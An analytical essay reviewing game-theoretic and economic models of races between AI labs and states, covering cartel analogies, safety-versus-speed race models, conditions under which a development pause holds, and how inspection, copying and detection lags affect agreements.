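Size explains much of Saudi Arabia's behaviour. When a country holds back oil, it loses the revenue from those barrels but earns a higher price on the rest. Suppose one country cuts its output by 100,000 barrels a day from its 1982 level. Ignoring production costs and the future value of the oil left in the ground, Saudi Arabia breaks even if its cut raises the world price by 1.5 per cent, while Iran needs a rise of 4.4 per cent and Venezuela 5.4 per cent. The cut raises the price by the same amount whichever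 country makes it, so if the rise is between 1.5 and 4.4 per cent, only Saudi Arabia of the three gains from cutting alone.

These figures cover three members over two years, and Iran was then at war with Iraq, which gave it a reason to sell more oil whatever its size. But Mason describes a similar pattern in U.S. industry. U.S. Steel, the largest American steelmaker, let its smaller rivals gain market share for decades. In the Great Depression, the big oil companies struggled to restrain small producers in Texas, and when the state set quotas, it favoured the small producers. The big companies also bought and stored the small producers' surplus oil, in effect a side payment, until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1940.

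Mason thinks attempts to ration output by firm size have generally struggled. But according to Bos and Harrington, the Norwegian cement cartel and several German cartels of the early twentieth century managed to divide demand in proportion to capacity.

### Which predictions hold up

The prediction about outsiders holds up best, since it fits both the counts of incomplete cartels and the behaviour of small firms. The prediction that inequality makes cooperation harder holds up well in experiments where firms choose quantities or have fixed capacities and can't talk, but Argenton and Müller's result suggests that the effect depends on the kind of competition.

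The theory does worse at predicting who will break an agreement. In the deal that Mason's unequal pairs failed to reach, the low-cost firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.52 to cooperate and the high-cost firm only 0.38, so the low-cost firm should have been harder to hold to the deal. Instead, the low-cost firm held back output and the high-cost firm did not. Saudi Arabia also held back output in OPEC. An analyst who checked only whether the leading lab would cheat could miss the more likely problem, which is cheating by the lagging lab.

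The thresholds are useful for ruling agreements out, but a discount factor above the threshold is weak evidence that an agreement will form or last, because participants in many experimental markets competed even when the discount factor exceeded it.

None of these firms or countries was trying to avoid a disaster that would also hit them. Saudi Arabia cut output partly because it was large enough to gain from its own cuts, and a lab might slow down alone for a similar reason if it expected to bear enough of the harm from going fast. Working out how large that share of the harm must be requires models that include the danger.

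## Who would agree to a pause when disaster is shared

Several economists and philosophers have modelled races in which the winner can cause a disaster that ruins everyone, including the winner. In most of these models, a competitor can move faster by taking fewer precautions, so the gap between competitors affects how much danger each will accept.

### Why a close race is dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

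A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A safe win by a rival is worth 1 minus the team's *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1. Enmity is therefore the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to turn a certain loss into a win. A team with an enmity of 0.5 gets 0.5 from a rival's safe win. It would prefer a win with a 40 per cent risk of disaster, which is worth 0.6, but not one with a 60 per cent risk, which is worth 0.4.

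Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, both have an enmity of 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader takes full precautions, the laggard can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.8. That win is worth almost 0.8, and losing is worth only 0.5, so the laggard does it. The leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. If the leader's safety level is S, the laggard must go down to S − 0.2 to win. It gives up once 0.5 × S ≥ S − 0.2, that is, once S ≤ 0.4. In general,

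leader's safety = gap / enmity,

up to the maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 the leader wins with a 60 per cent risk of disaster, and with a gap of 0.05 the risk is 90 per cent. A gap of 0.5 or more lets it take every precaution. The laggard cuts its safety too, to 0.2 in the first case, and still loses.

These risks are so high partly because the lab with the best score always wins. A lab just behind the leader needs only a tiny cut in safety to get in front, and the leader has to make that cut useless.

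### Knowing where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random from a range:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

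Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has little reason to gamble. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When everybody knows both capabilities, two strong teams that are close will also cut safety, which makes full knowledge worse in the first row. In the second row, weak teams are more common, and a weak team that can see it is far behind stops trying to catch up.

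*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the same race. It calls a race *decisive* if a small lead in the score makes victory much more likely. At a decisiveness of 1, a lab with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time, and at 10 it wins 73 per cent. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting safety barely improves a lab's chance of winning when luck mostly decides the race. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only above a decisiveness of about 6.

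Races may become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and it spent heavily to finish sooner.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with other historical cases, some of which fit better than others. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed a close rival's progress and set off a race. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret and avoided a race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also blame the American missile build-up on a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States knew that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, yet it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of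 being behind can't explain most of the build-up.

Information about whether a rival AI lab is keeping to a pause has to be kept separate from information about how advanced that lab is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster. Evaluators inside a lab could report whether it had broken a promise without telling its rivals how capable its best model was. This would help a pause hold without showing a lagging lab that it was close enough to overtake the leader.

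### A pause between two states

The teams in these races choose how careful to be, but none of them can propose a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states the option to propose one in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant mental work. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, so they are not neutral about the answer.

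Their model has five quantities:

- The *gap* is the leader's advantage in capability, which combines such things as computing power, research progress and national income. It is 0 when the states are level.
- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 it gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of a disaster, measured against a safe win worth 1. Disaster gives both states −C.
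- *σ* (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the more luck decides who wins.
- *s* is the safety level. A state that pauses has s = 1, and a state that races has s = 0.85, which means a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins.

If s₁ is a state's own safety level and s₂ is its rival's, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁) × C] + P(lose) × [s₂ × (1 − W) − (1 − s₂) × C].

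When both states follow the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the rival and loses the same amount of safety.

If disaster is as bad as victory is good (W = C = 1), and σ and the gap are both 0.1, then when both labs pause, the leader wins 73 per cent of the time and the laggard 27 per cent, for payoffs of 0.73 and 0.27. If the leader breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to 92 per cent, but a 15 per cent chance of disaster makes each win worth only 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. Its payoff falls to 0.65, so it keeps the pause. If the laggard breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to 62 per cent and its payoff to 0.44, so it races.

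Repeating this comparison for every value of C gives a threshold above which each state pauses. Let q be the *rival's* chance of winning when both states follow the same policy, and let B = (1 − s) / σ, which is 1.5 here. A state matches its rival's pause if

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1,

and it pauses even though its rival races if

C ≥ s × W × q × (e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

With the values above, these become C ≥ 5.18q − 1 and C ≥ 19.73q − 1. Applying each to the leader and the laggard gives four thresholds. If a threshold is negative, the state pauses at any C above 0.

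| Gap | Leader's chance of winning under equal policies | Leader matches a pause if C is above | Laggard matches a pause if C is above | Leader pauses alone if C is above | Laggard pauses alone if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0 | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.38 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 17.79 |

It is hard to judge what a C of 2.79 would mean to a government, but C converts into the enmity used in older models, which equals W / (1 + C). At W = 1, a C of 2.79 is an enmity of 0.26. A laggard 0.1 behind will therefore match a pause only if it would refuse to take a 26 per cent risk of disaster to turn certain defeat into victory. For a laggard 0.3 behind, the figure is 20 per cent.

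Roussel and colleagues say they go beyond Armstrong and colleagues by letting the loss from disaster exceed the gain from victory. The conversion shows that this is only a change of scale, because any enmity below 1 already makes disaster worse than losing in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A full pause is stable in Roussel and colleagues' model mainly because of luck and the rule that a state must take either every precaution or a fixed 15 per cent risk.

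### What a large or small lead changes

At a gap of 0.1, the leader pauses alone only if C is above 4.31, because a laggard that raced would gain 0.15 and move in front, cutting the leader's chance of winning from 73 to 38 per cent. At a gap of 0.3, the leader would still be ahead after the laggard gained 0.15. Its chance of winning would fall only from 95 to 82 per cent, and its own AI would be safe. Even if disaster were no worse than defeat, pausing would give the leader 0.82, while racing against a racing laggard would give it 95 per cent of 0.85, or about 0.81.

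The laggard's threshold moves the other way. A state that is far behind has very little chance of winning a careful race. At a gap of 0.3, racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent, so it keeps racing until C reaches 3.93. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Even without an agreement, the overall risk of disaster is 2.7 per cent (18 per cent of 15 per cent), compared with 15 per cent if both race.

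When the lead is small, with a gap of 0.1, and C is between 2.79 and 4.31, each state would match a pause but neither would pause alone, so both pausing and both racing are stable. Roussel and colleagues call this case Trust. At C = 3, the leader does better by pausing if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the laggard will pause, while the laggard needs to be 86 per cent sure that the leader will. If the leader races while the laggard pauses, the laggard has less than an 8 per cent chance of winning and faces nearly the full risk of disaster. Even if the leader does pause, the laggard gains little by pausing too. In a pause between close rivals, inspecting the leader may therefore be more important than inspecting the laggard.

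For a pause by both states to be the only stable outcome, C must be at least 8.86 when the states are equal and 4.31 when the gap is 0.1. This minimum falls to about 3.1 at a gap of 0.13, then rises to 3.93 at a gap of 0.3. A moderate lead is best for a pause because the leader can risk pausing first and the laggard still has something to lose. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the size of the gap also determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

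The prediction that the weaker side is harder to restrain fits the cartel experiments and OPEC, where the smaller producers overproduced. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that the player who is behind is harder to restrain. Its participants often chose the unsafe option even when their own risk could reach 90 per cent. That risk was private, though, so the experiment is evidence about the temptation to gamble, not about how people act when disaster is shared.

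*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a more cautious laggard than Roussel does. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Much of the disagreement comes from W, the value of what the loser gets. Roussel's distant laggard gambles because it gets nothing if it loses. If W were 0.2, it would match a pause at any C, even at a gap of 0.3.

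### Whether a worse disaster helps

In Roussel's model, players always pause if the cost of disaster, C, is high enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. When the same disaster would hit every player, its cost lowers the payoffs from deploying first and from waiting by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A worse disaster therefore doesn't deter the race, and it widens the range of cases in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

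The two results depend on how much a player can lower the total danger by holding back, because the cost of disaster matters most to a player whose choice changes the risk. Tan assumes that a player who waits faces the same risk from its rival's AI as it would from its own. That is nearly true of Roussel's laggard. At a gap of 0.1, if the laggard pauses alone, the leader still wins 92 per cent of the time, so the risk falls only from 15 to 13.9 per cent. The laggard therefore needs a C above 13. If the leader pauses alone, the risk falls to 9.3 per cent at the same gap and to 2.7 per cent at a gap of 0.3.

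When both sides can pause together, the cost of a disaster still affects their choice, because joint restraint removes the risk. Tan describes a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once that cost exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan replies that the paper models a choice made before the race begins, whereas a player already in a race has to assume that the other will keep going. A credible offer to stop together is therefore worth far more than a stronger warning. Tan proposes private liability for unsafe deployment and a duty on the winner to share the prize. Sharing the prize lowers W, and with W at 0.7 and a gap of 0.1, the laggard in Roussel's model matches a pause at a C of 1.65 instead of 2.79.

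### How much the assumptions matter

The 15 per cent risk comes from expert surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite one of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous outcome. That is a judgement about AI as a whole, not about the extra risk of racing instead of pausing. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses 75 per cent for development at full speed and 25 per cent as its low case. Putting other risks into Roussel's formulas, with a gap of 0.1 and everything else unchanged, gives:

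| Risk of disaster from racing | Leader matches a pause if C is above | Laggard matches a pause if C is above | Leader pauses alone if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.12 | 4.75 | 2.31 |
| 15% | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.68 | 8.02 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 161 |

A higher risk makes it easier for both states to pause together and much harder for one to pause alone. The last column looks odd because s sets both the risk a state accepts and how far it moves ahead of a paused rival, so a state that accepts a 75 per cent risk moves five times as far ahead as one that accepts 15 per cent. If racing always gained the same 0.15, a leader facing a 75 per cent risk would pause alone at any C. Whether accepting more risk increases speed that much is an empirical question, and the advice depends heavily on the answer.

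Limiting the choice to a full pause or a fixed 15 per cent risk also leaves out small breaches, which are harder to deter than large ones. A 15 per cent cut in precautions carries 15 times the risk of a 1 per cent cut, but at a gap of 0.1 the share of the laggard's wins that would come from the extra speed is only about 8 times as large, 57 per cent instead of 7. If states can cut precautions as finely as they like, the threshold for keeping a full pause becomes W × q / σ − 1. At a gap of 0.1 that is 1.69 for the leader and 6.31 for the laggard, more than twice the laggard's original 2.79. An agreement that neither side would openly abandon could still erode as states shorten tests and read the rules generously.

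In this model, pausing means developing superintelligence with full precautions. One of the two states always wins, even if both pause, which is why the leader likes a joint pause so much. A permanent ban would give the leader no chance to win. Although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, their formula has no outcome in which nobody builds it.

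The states also choose only once, so a leader that pauses at a gap of 0.3 gives up only 0.15, whereas a real laggard could keep gaining month after month. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms instead choose their speed at every date, and firms with equal capabilities pause together only while those capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold. A single choice between racing and pausing also can't represent a six-week delay such as Anthropic's.

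More players probably make a pause harder, as Roussel and colleagues expect. When everybody's capabilities are known (the first row of the information table), going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent by Armstrong's formula, because the top two are more likely to be close. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of those resources into speed and the risk rises.

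Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C, the loss a state thinks it would suffer in a disaster. This assumption matters less than it seems, because each state's threshold for matching a pause depends only on its own C. At a gap of 0.1, a leader with a C of 1 and a laggard with a C of 3 would both match a pause. The harder problem is that neither state can observe the other's C, and each has a reason to misstate its own.

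States may also be a poor guide to firms. A government that loses a race to superintelligence might fear domination by its rival, whereas a lab that loses usually still has customers, so its W is lower. But a company that cares only about profit can't lose more than everything it has, so disaster is worth 0 to it, the same as bankruptcy, and C is 0. At a gap of 0.1, the leading company would then match a pause if W is below 0.72, and the lagging company only if W is below 0.26. In the two-lab example with a six-month lead, the laggard earned 23 for every 77 that the leader earned, which gives a W of 0.70. That leader would just about match a pause, and the laggard would not. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them.

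A company's owners and managers would personally suffer in a disaster, so the company's C may be well above 0. Governments are less unified than the model's two players. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face a four-year election cycle, which can reward short-term choices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to W = 1. The paper also argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, the relevant threshold for the United States is the one for matching a pause, which is much lower than the one for pausing alone.

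At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take these replies as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. In Roussel's model, a leader at a gap of 0.1 would behave this way for any C between 0.39 and 4.31. Leaders across that range would give the same answer, although one at the bottom would accept a 72 per cent risk of disaster to avoid losing and one at the top only 19 per cent.

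## How long a leader can stay paused before it is caught

How long a leader can pause without losing its lead depends on how quickly the laggard closes the gap, and three papers from autumn 2026 make quite different assumptions about that speed.

### Waiting for the laggard

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, September 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A *safety threshold*, which represents how much capability people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1.

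No disaster can happen while the leader's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, depends only on the leader's capability and can grow with its distance above the threshold.

Each firm's profit at any moment is

e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability),

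where a is larger than b, so both firms earn more when they advance together. They care only about profit. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would slow down more readily.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. They can both *pace*, which means moving at speed g and staying on the threshold, or they can both race. Their profits grow at a rate of g(a − b) if they pace and a − b if they race. Profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1 / (r − x) today, where r is the discount rate (a higher r means a less patient firm). A constant hazard h works like extra impatience. The two options are therefore worth

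1 / (r − g(a − b)) for pacing and 1 / (r + h − (a − b)) for racing.

Pacing is worth more than racing if h is above the lower cut-off, (1 − g)(a − b). Below it, either firm would gain by racing, so pacing can't last.

The upper cut-off is (1 − g)a. A firm whose rival will race regardless can't affect the rival's progress, so b drops out, and the firm gives up only its own growth by slowing. If h is above this cut-off, even that firm would gain by slowing for a while, so it is no longer stable for both firms to race. Between the cut-offs, pacing and racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant h that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

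The easy case is when the firms are level. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader either keeps racing or waits and loses its whole lead.

In the example, a is 2, b is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead, and if it slows to the safe pace, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat until then because its own progress and its rival's cancel out. The value of slowing therefore depends on what happens after the laggard catches up. Payoffs in the table are relative to the leader's initial profit, and the middle row follows from the same formulas.

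| What happens | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| The leader races from the start | 0.3448 |
| The leader slows, the laggard draws level, and both then pace | 0.3699 |
| The leader slows, the laggard draws level, and both then race | 0.3396 |

A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5 per cent. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the leader gains about 7 per cent, so the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will do this. The rival gains 36 per cent in the same case.

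A bigger lead makes waiting less attractive. With these numbers, waiting immediately is better than racing forever only if the lead is below about 0.29. In Roussel's model, a bigger lead made the leader more willing to pause alone, because the laggard could gain only a fixed amount, whereas here it takes the whole lead.

The leader also won't wait if it is already far above the threshold, because the danger continues during a pause and safety would take too long to catch up. Faster safety progress helps by lowering both cut-offs. If g rose to 0.75, the cut-offs would halve to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would then rule out the equilibrium in which both firms race.

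### When rivals see new models late

Labs keep new models internal for a time, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag, L, before a new model earns profit, creates danger or becomes visible to the rival. A firm can therefore race in secret for a period of L. If safety advances at a fraction g of full speed, the firm is (1 − g) × L ahead when its rival notices, and it keeps that lead because both firms have the same top speed. For example, if safety advances at half of full speed and models stay hidden for four months, a firm that cheats gains a permanent lead of two months.

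If the hazard is below the lower cut-off, pacing fails no matter how short the lag is. Above the upper cut-off, pacing can survive any lag, because a lab would not benefit from racing even if its rival never noticed. Between the cut-offs, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the example's other numbers, that maximum is 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, it is 0.09. Labs that think the danger is moderate therefore need to detect each other's progress much sooner than labs that think it is severe.

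Evaluators inside the labs could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Even then, both firms racing remains an equilibrium for any positive lag, so early disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

Better information can also discourage stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't restart, Fudenberg and Koh find that each firm would like to stop second, once it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Faster news makes waiting for that confirmation more attractive. They also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster news can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only much faster news restores it.

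### Why copying can buy the leader time

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026, models two states, a leader and a laggard six months behind. The laggard mostly copies the leader, and its copying slows as the gap shrinks. The paper's numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any country can do.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the laggard makes one month of progress a month, 0.8 of it from copying and 0.2 from its own research. With a gap of six months, copying closes 13.3 per cent of the gap each month. If the leader now stops, the laggard is still 1.9 months behind after half a year. It has little left to copy and has to finish mostly on its own research. The time it needs is

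ln(1 + u) / d,

where d is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month and u is copying divided by own research when the leader stops. Here u is 4 and d is 0.133, which gives 12.1 months. A laggard that made the same initial progress entirely through its own research would need only six.

The 12 months a rival would need is an assumption, however, so *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) can't confirm that a leader has a year. Gan acknowledges that the estimate comes from the AI Futures Project. The paper combines it with the six-month lag and calculates that the two are consistent if copying supplies 81 per cent of the laggard's initial progress in the full model. By the simpler formula, the share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month lag.

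Large-scale copying is at least plausible. Lawfare gives the example of Google, which published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, after which OpenAI used it to take the lead. Six months is also a reasonable estimate of China's lag, since Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones.

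A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances at least as fast as the laggard could through its own research, the laggard never overtakes it, because copying can only bring the laggard level. In Gan's calibration, using just under 1 per cent of the leader's computing power for capability research is enough. But the leader would then be barely in front and have almost no time to react if the laggard sped up.

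The leader could try to lengthen the 12 months by making copying harder or by limiting the laggard's own research. Halving the rate of copying gives 14.9 months, and slowing the laggard's own research by a quarter gives 13.5.

How much a pause by the leader alone would help depends on whether all danger ends once one country completes the 18-month transition to AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan assumes that it does. In that scenario, the leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 if it lasts the full 12 months and the leader keeps doing safety research. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 per cent. If the laggard's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 per cent to 94.

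### The response window

During a joint pause, either country could secretly restart. The *response window* is the time the other has to find out and respond before it is too late. If the laggard cheats, Gan defines the window as the time the laggard needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep acquiring chips. If research capacity doubles every year, as in Gan's calibration, the laggard's own research in the simplified example would be four times as fast after two years. This would reduce u from 4 to 1 and the catch-up time from 12.1 months to 5.2 months. Gan's full model gives 5.74 months.

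A fixed deadline for inspectors is risky because a secret programme needs less time to catch up if it begins later in the pause. A one-year deadline is just soon enough for a programme that begins at the start. But one that begins in month 12 needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so inspectors who found it after ten months would meet the deadline and still be too late.

To see how long an agreement could last, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent. As the time available to catch cheating shrinks, inspectors must find secret programmes at a faster rate to keep that chance the same, and each country must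 spend more on inspections.

| Month of the pause | Laggard's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement works only if the laggard would need at least 6.89 months to catch up, and its catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. At month 24, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost so much that both countries would rather race and each receive a payoff of 1. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a five-year pause.

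This kind of deterrence is fairly weak protection. The inspections only make cheating unattractive on average, so a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it 68 per cent of the time.

### How far the date moves

Gan varies the example in several ways, and the date changes a great deal.

| Change to the example | When the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Until month 31.8 |
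| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | Until month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | Until month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of the control in a race, not 50 | Until month 10.8 |
| The leader could also cheat, and its rival's window shrinks too | Until month 12.4 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | Until month 25.5 |
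| The laggard has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind | Never |

Cheap inspections matter most. This supports a recommendation by IFP, a Washington think tank, that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

Gan may assume too weak a laggard. At equal capability, the laggard's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which under Gan's square-root rule means it has about a sixtieth of the leader's computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese labs have a sixteenth, which would raise the speed to 25 per cent. In the closest case Gan reports, at 27 per cent, the laggard catches up in 9.1 months and the agreement holds only until month 8.

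The danger of racing also affects the result, because a country must be willing to restart when it catches the other cheating. The example assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both race. Gan's own scenario uses 80 per cent, a level at which the leader would rather keep waiting than rejoin the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. In a milder scenario where racing carries a 28 per cent risk, the countries gain too little from cooperating to justify inspections for long, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

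Being overtaken may not decide the race either. If the laggard cheats from the start while the leader waits out the full 36 months of the proposed pause, the laggard passes the leader's frozen position. But it then has nobody to copy, and the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. The response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the country in front could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

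### What rivals do when one lab slows

Gan's other November working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs within one country, also with illustrative numbers. Three labs start level. Each chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and keeps to it. If they race, they devote 50 per cent and finish the transition in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint value would cut that share to 0.06 per cent, lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 per cent.

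If only one lab holds back, the other two slow down a little:

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that restrains itself alone achieves between 27 and 30 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab. But by the paper's formula, a lab that cuts research to 0.06 per cent finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from one in three to roughly one in 80.

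Its rivals respond only partially, because they face two opposing incentives. When one competitor holds back, an extra month's lead raises each rival's chance of winning by more than it did before. But each rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, because it is now more likely to win the prize. If the competitor holds back only slightly, the second incentive is stronger, and rivals slow down, only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, where N is the number of labs. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times as much, which is exactly the threshold for three labs. With four labs the threshold would be eight, so rivals would want to speed up, although in the calibration four labs are already racing as fast as they can.

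If labs publish every finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier. A lab that does more research then brings its rivals forward as much as itself, so it can't get ahead. Its research also adds to a risk now common to every lab's work, so it weighs the whole risk against the benefit of finishing sooner. Gan finds that the labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, without anyone having to enforce it.

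Removing only the contest would leave labs spending 0.33 per cent on research and cut the risk from 75 per cent to 12. Making each lab also count the full danger that its research adds would cut it to 6 per cent, so removing the contest accounts for most of the total reduction. But its share depends on the order of the changes. If labs already counted that danger, removing the contest would cut the risk from 33 per cent to 6, which is only 39 per cent of the total reduction.

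In practice, publication would work less well, because labs publish late and leave things out, and because foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan's two papers conflict here, since publishing slows the race at home but helps a foreign laggard copy. In the simplified example, doubling the rate of copying would cut the time to catch a stopped leader from 12.1 months to 8.2. A country whose labs published everything could therefore pause for less time before a rival caught up.

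### What the papers assume about catching up

| Paper | How a laggard gains on the leader | Time for a laggard six months behind to catch a stopped leader |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Its own progress, at the same top speed as the leader | 6 months |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Mostly copying, which fades as the gap closes | 12 months at first, 5.74 after two years of a joint pause |
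| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | No copying, unless labs publish everything | Not modelled, because the labs start level |

Gan's month 18.9 depends most on these assumptions. If the laggard needed only six months, as it would in Fudenberg and Koh's model, its window would already be shorter than 6.89 months on the first day. A joint pause could then never hold at Gan's inspection cost, even though the laggard's progress would look the same from outside while the leader was still moving.

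Fudenberg and Koh's cut-offs for level firms depend less on how quickly a laggard catches up than their results for unequal firms and for secret racing, which assume that a leader that races keeps its lead forever. If rivals could copy the leader, its racing would speed them up too. The leader would then lose less by waiting, and a secret head start would be worth less, so pacing could probably survive longer detection lags. But labs can't easily copy a model they don't know about, so copying would help only once the lag was over.

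In Gan's model, copying would weaken competition and so slow the race. A lab that held back alone would also lose less, because it could learn from the labs ahead. But its rivals would still create most of the danger, so its restraint would achieve much less than a rule that applied to every lab.

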